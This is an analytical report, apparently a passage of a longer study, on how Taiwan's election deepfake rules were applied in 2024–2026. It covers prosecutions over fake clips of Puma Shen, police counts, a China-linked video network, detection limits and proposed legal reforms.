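The evidence in this case was unusually easy to obtain. The speaker had appeared under his own name on a live stream, the supplier testified, and the messages survived. In most of the deepfake cases, investigators would have to identify the person behind an anonymous account, possibly abroad, before they could try to prove what that person knew. Even here, an indictment took 31 months, so the two-year difference between the maximum sentences probably did little to deter someone posting from outside Taiwan.

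### Whether deepfakes affected the result

Lai won the presidency although many of the known fakes targeted him. The fakes therefore did not defeat him, but they could still have had a smaller effect, and the DPP lost its legislative majority on the same day. The main assessments nevertheless agree that deepfakes had little influence.

The FactCheck Center's analysis of 25 December 2023 found relatively few deepfakes; simple manipulations, such as old footage with false captions, were much more common. Li's follow-up describes more AI videos, in more varied formats, during the final month. 陳 (*【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*) concluded from the Center's monitoring that the videos promoted by fake accounts had not had much influence. Microsoft similarly judged that the effect of such content in swaying audiences "remains low", but warned that this could change (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024).

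These assessments rely mainly on what circulated and how widely it seemed to spread. They are fairly convincing about clips that platforms removed early, since a video few people saw could hardly have changed many votes. They are less informative about copies shared in private chats, where fact-checkers see only what users send them.

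## The 2025 recall votes and the 2026 local elections

In July and August 2025, Taiwan held votes on recalling 31 KMT legislators and the mayor of Hsinchu, Kao Hung-an, all of whom kept their offices. The deepfake rules applied to these votes, but it is unclear whether anyone used them. Reports on the 2026 cases do not mention any prosecution or request to remove a deepfake from the recalls, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. The procedure for removing deepfakes would not have covered most of the campaigning, because campaigners had spent months collecting signatures before it became available.

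Much more is documented about the local elections of 28 November 2026. Prosecutors announced an indictment under the deepfake offence eight days before the vote, and the Interior Ministry later published a count of the deepfakes that police had found.

### Prosecutors' centres and a reporting site

On 4 June 2026 Taipei prosecutors set up a centre for deepfake cases of national importance, on the instructions of the acting prosecutor-general, Hsu Hsi-hsiang. A head prosecutor and three colleagues were to handle the cases, according to the Central News Agency's *北檢成立重大深偽假訊息處理中心 專責檢察官偵辦* (2026). ETtoday's *防AI干擾年底大選* (2026) reported that Hsu's office also told every district prosecutors' office to open its own centre for major false information.

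According to Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026), a machine-written news summary, prosecutors could respond to a fake by publishing a correction, notifying the platform so that it removed the material, or asking the Criminal Investigation Bureau to stop a website's domain name from resolving. None of these steps seems to need an application from the candidate, so prosecutors could also act on a fake of someone who was not standing for election, such as a former president, although the platform would not face the two-day deadline in that case.

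The Ministry of Digital Affairs ran a separate website for reporting election deepfakes. Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, was among those who used it. On 5 November his campaign said Meta, which owns Facebook and Threads, had removed a clip that faked his voice 73 minutes after the campaign reported it, according to 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026).

Removal in 73 minutes is far quicker than the law requires, but the figure covers one clip and was timed by a campaign that was pleased with the outcome. It is also unclear whether the police had already examined the clip. Police that month advised candidates to apply for an examination first and then use the website to get the clip taken down. If Shen's team did this, the 73 minutes does not include the wait for the police.

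### The recording about kickbacks

Shen, a DPP legislator and long-standing critic of Beijing, was challenging the KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an. He had co-founded Kuma Academy, which trains civilians to cope with an invasion. In late October a recording circulated in which a voice very like his admitted using the academy to take kickbacks on arms purchases from the United States. Subtitles presented it as a secretly taped private conversation.

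According to prosecutors, a man surnamed Cheng saw the clip at about midnight on 30 October on a Facebook page that used another name. He downloaded it to his phone without checking it and posted it publicly on Threads at about 12.30 a.m. (詹, 2026, *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*).

Taoyuan prosecutors assigned the Investigation Bureau's New Taipei office to the case. Investigators identified the account holder, arrested Cheng in Taoyuan's Zhongli district and seized his phone. Prosecutors asked a court to hold him in custody without outside contact. The court instead released him on bail of NT$100,000 (about US$3,200) and barred him from leaving the country.

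On 19 November the prosecutors indicted Cheng under Article 104 of the Public Officials Election Act for spreading a deepfake to get a candidate defeated. They asked for one year in prison, arguing that he had damaged Shen's reputation and that false material spreads extremely fast online. They announced the indictment the next day.

The process took 20 days, compared with 31 months for Hou Han-ting's forged document. Suspects are usually hard to find, but Cheng was in Taiwan and had used an account that investigators could trace to him. However, he was someone who had reposted the clip, and in their account of the case the prosecutors do not identify who made it or who ran the Facebook page.

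Cheng's state of mind could be the hardest part of the case to prove. The prosecutors stressed that he had not verified the clip, which is different from knowing that it was fake. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 judgment, he has a defence if he had reasonable grounds for believing it. Prosecutors can argue that a stranger's post with subtitles about a secret tape gave him no such grounds. If the court agrees, people who share clips carelessly will be at much greater risk than the 2008 judgment suggests. The case looks rather weak if the court requires proof of deliberate fabrication, unless the phone contains better evidence.

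The one-year sentence that prosecutors requested is well within the five-year maximum for the older election falsehood offence, so they could have asked for the same punishment before 2023.

### A fake photograph in June

Another man who reposted a fake picture of Shen, surnamed Wu and in his sixties, avoided trial through deferred prosecution. On 7 June he shared on Facebook a picture that appeared to show Shen with a naked woman beside a table of drug paraphernalia. He put a genuine photograph of Shen underneath and asked whether anyone could recognise the person. Taipei Times' *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026) reports that Wu admitted knowing the picture was fake and apologised publicly.

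In October, Taipei prosecutors deferred Shen's prosecution for two years on condition that he attend ten legal education sessions, and he agreed. The offence was aggravated defamation under the Criminal Code, punishable by up to two years in prison, rather than the deepfake offence or the older election falsehood offence.

Timing probably explains the choice, because Wu posted the picture 12 weeks before candidate registration opened on 31 August, and in prevailing practice nobody counts as a candidate before registering. It may also have mattered that the picture was a still image, since the head of the National Police Agency later said that the election law's rules did not cover pictures. That reading of the law is debatable, because a faked photograph can show a real person doing something they never did, and the Investigation Bureau called Wu's picture a deepfake.

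Wu went to classes even though he admitted knowing that he was spreading a fake, while Cheng, whom prosecutors accused of failing to check, faces a possible prison sentence. Wu's remorse and clean record counted in his favour, and Cheng posted his clip only four weeks before the vote, when it could do more harm. Still, much of the difference seems to come from the date of registration.

In Wu's case, too, investigators could not reach the original source. The picture first appeared on X, posted by an account whose IP address they traced to China. Prosecutors opened a separate investigation into who had made the picture.

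### Chen Su-yueh's demand to the platforms

In September, Chen Su-yueh, a DPP legislator running for magistrate of Changhua County, tried to use the removal procedure against a video on Facebook and Threads. The video showed two other candidates complaining about how hard the election was, followed by a figure resembling Chen who said she could win lying down. Her campaign said she had never said this, according to Yam News' *遭深偽AI製作不實影片 民進黨陳素月總部提告* (2026).

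Chen's team went to the police on 9 September and held a press conference the next day. Her lawyers said they had written to the platforms to demand the video's removal within two days, as the Public Officials Election Act required. According to Yam News' *陳素月競選團隊遏止AI深偽抹黑 公布檢舉專線捍衛民主* (2026), they showed reporters a comparison of the footage and a receipt for the police report.

A receipt is easy to mistake for a police finding, but it proves only that the police have accepted a complaint. The campaign did not mention having a finding, though Chen had four lawyers at the press conference. Without a finding, the platforms probably had no legal duty to act yet, whatever the letter said.

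The candidate invoked the procedure, but it is unclear whether the platforms complied. The press reports date from the day of the press conference, before the two days were up, and do not mention a reply.

Somebody had paid to advertise the video, which should help investigators because platforms must keep records of who pays for election advertisements. Police technology specialists were to trace both the video and the payment. A paid post usually leaves more evidence than a free one from an anonymous account, though an advertiser can use a false name or a borrowed card.

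The maker might also call the video satire, since a candidate boasting that she can win lying down is close to an ordinary political joke about a front-runner.

### What the police counted

On 3 December the Interior Ministry published its figures for the election. Police had handled 316 reports of false information and transferred 188 cases, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. They found 21 deepfakes, 13 of which involved the Public Officials Election Act (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). The other eight presumably fell under other laws, such as those on fraud or sexual images.

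Earlier headlines were more alarming. On 11 November, 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026) linked 219 cases to deepfake videos. That figure almost certainly covers false information of all kinds, because it fits the police's running total for such cases. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) gives that total as of five days later.

| Count | Reports or cases of false information | Transferred to prosecutors |
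|---|---|---|
| Published 11 November (三立新聞網) | 219 | 176 people |
| To 16 November (Chew) | 251 | 145 cases, 193 people |
| Published 3 December (林) | 316 | 188 cases, 249 people |

Most of this material was more familiar. The Criminal Investigation Bureau said smears against candidates and their associates were the most common type, followed by types such as invented opinion polls, impersonation and rumours of electoral fraud. Some smears did use AI. In October, Yunlin prosecutors began investigating AI videos, spread through local chat groups, about the private life of Liu Chien-kuo, the DPP's candidate for magistrate (三立新聞網, *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！*, 2026).

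The ministry's count of 21 deepfakes covers only cases that police confirmed, so it is a minimum. The reported figures omit how many candidates applied for an examination, how long the police took and how many requests reached a platform. Without those numbers, nobody outside the government can tell whether candidates found the removal procedure useful.

### Videos from a China-linked network

A joint investigation by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, found far more fakes than the police did. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that a network linked to China had published more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

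The evidence for the link to China is circumstantial but fairly strong when taken together. Some of the accounts had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had accused of running influence operations. Accounts presented as Taiwanese used simplified characters, which people in Taiwan do not normally write, and posted mainly during office hours. This evidence does not prove that the Chinese government ordered the videos.

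The gap between the 500 videos and the 21 police findings is not a count of crimes the police missed. Many of the videos attacked President Lai and former president Tsai, whom the deepfake rules did not protect because they were not candidates in 2026. Others showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or Tsai in a pop dance, which few viewers would have taken for real footage. A single police case may also cover several clips. But a video that put Shen's face on a man taking drugs would meet the definition, and a video of an invented classroom fight between Shen and the KMT candidate Ko Chih-en might too, if any viewers believed it was real.

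Taiwanese officials meanwhile flagged nearly 2,700 suspected Chinese accounts on Threads to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) adds that officials counted 2,150 AI videos in the campaign and that Meta removed the accounts. Meta could remove them without a police finding on each video, and removing an account also prevents it from posting more videos.

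By then many people had probably seen the posts. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that studies Chinese influence operations, found that posts from just 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had attracted more than 25 million views. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported the finding on 4 December. View counts include repeat viewers and people outside Taiwan, so they are weak evidence of any effect on votes. The DPP, the party under attack, had mixed results, taking Taichung from the KMT but failing to win Taipei.

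Criminal law reached few of the people behind such campaigns. All 193 suspects in the mid-November police count were Taiwanese. Kuo Shih-chieh, a deputy head of the National Police Agency, said it was hard to tell whether false information came from China because the people posting it used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. After the vote, police traced supposed sexual images of a candidate to IP addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore. The people responsible had used data centres and VPNs there, so they may live elsewhere.

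### Limits of detection

Before the campaign began, some politicians worried about the police's ability to examine clips. At a legislative committee on 16 July, Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator running for magistrate of Hsinchu County, pointed out that only the Criminal Investigation Bureau had the detection software. She said thousands of candidates would turn first to their local police stations, which could not examine clips. She asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived in one day during the last week of the campaign, according to Yam News' *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞* (2026).

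Hsu was an opposition candidate and had reason to criticise the ministry, but her point about capacity was sound because the police have no deadline for examining clips. The final count of 21 deepfakes suggests that the flood she feared did not arrive, though this is not conclusive because the police also need time to examine genuine and doubtful clips.

The accuracy of detection tools is a separate problem. For Wu's photograph, the Investigation Bureau used three, including Reality Defender, the one it had used on the Ko recording in 2023. Agreement among several tools is better evidence than a single score, though they may all make the same errors. Wu's admission that the picture was fake was stronger confirmation than any of the tools' results.

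Fact-checkers had stronger evidence about the drug video of Shen. Fact Link, a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation, found the original clip, in which a Chinese internet user inhaled something and blew out smoke. The background and small details matched, so someone had evidently replaced the man's face. Hsu Chih-chung, who had also examined the Lai alliance video in 2023, confirmed that AI had generated part of the footage, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026). Anyone can check such a comparison, but the method doesn't work on a wholly synthetic recording, such as a cloned voice reading a new script, because no original exists.

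The digital ministry hoped that labels would reduce the need for such investigative work. Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026) describes a three-part plan. Users would declare AI-made images when they uploaded them. Platforms would scan for the invisible marks that most AI tools add, and would label whatever users had not declared. A complaints channel would handle the rest. The official in charge, Tsai Shou-chuan, acknowledged that people can strip out the marks and that platforms will miss some images.

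In late October, a month before the vote, the ministry was still negotiating. Tsai said that Google was moving faster than Meta, and that the messaging service LINE would at first label only public content, such as advertisements, to protect private chats. The labels would therefore not cover group chats like those where the Yunlin videos spread.

### Proposals to extend the law

In July, Mong-Hwa Chin, who heads the technology law institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, proposed that anyone using AI to imitate another person's voice or image in political material should have to disclose it. He also wanted clearer penalties for passing a fake off as real, according to the Central News Agency's *AI深偽政治宣傳恐危害民主 學者籲建立揭露管理機制* (2026). The deepfake offence already punishes some of the deception he described, but prosecutors could enforce a duty to disclose without proving that someone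 meant to change an election result. The duty would also give honest satirists a clear rule, though anonymous posters abroad would ignore it.

On 3 December, after the vote, Chang Jung-hsin, the head of the National Police Agency, said that the election law's rules covered only deepfaked audio and video, and that legislators might need to add text and pictures. The Interior Ministry said it would work with other agencies and the platforms on a takedown mechanism for false information in general. Platforms currently decide under their own rules whether to remove falsehoods that are not deepfakes.

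Adding pictures to the law would be fairly simple, because the police would still be deciding whether someone had faked an image of a real person. It would also settle the doubt about photographs like the one Wu shared, but it would not cover every misleading picture. In October a fake film poster showed Mayor Chiang as a gunman eliminating his opponents, and his campaign went to the police to say that it had not made the poster. Nobody would think Chiang had really shot anyone, but the poster was deceptive about who had published it.

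Text is much harder to judge than a recording. An examiner can look for technical traces of synthesis or for an original recording, but to decide whether a post about a candidate's land deals is false, the police would have to investigate the deals, and they might have to separate factual claims from opinion. Hsu Hsin-ying had raised this objection in July, when she criticised the ministry for having police forces set up teams to investigate false information. She doubted that ordinary officers could make distinctions in a few hours that take judges months, and feared that the party in power would benefit.

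The argument for a wider rule is that deepfakes made up only a small share of what police handled. The present procedure gives the person who posted a clip no hearing and no appeal against the police finding, which is easier to defend when the question is technical. If the ministry wants to extend the procedure to disputed claims, it will need opposition votes in the legislature, as well as an independent decision-maker or at least a quick appeal to a court.
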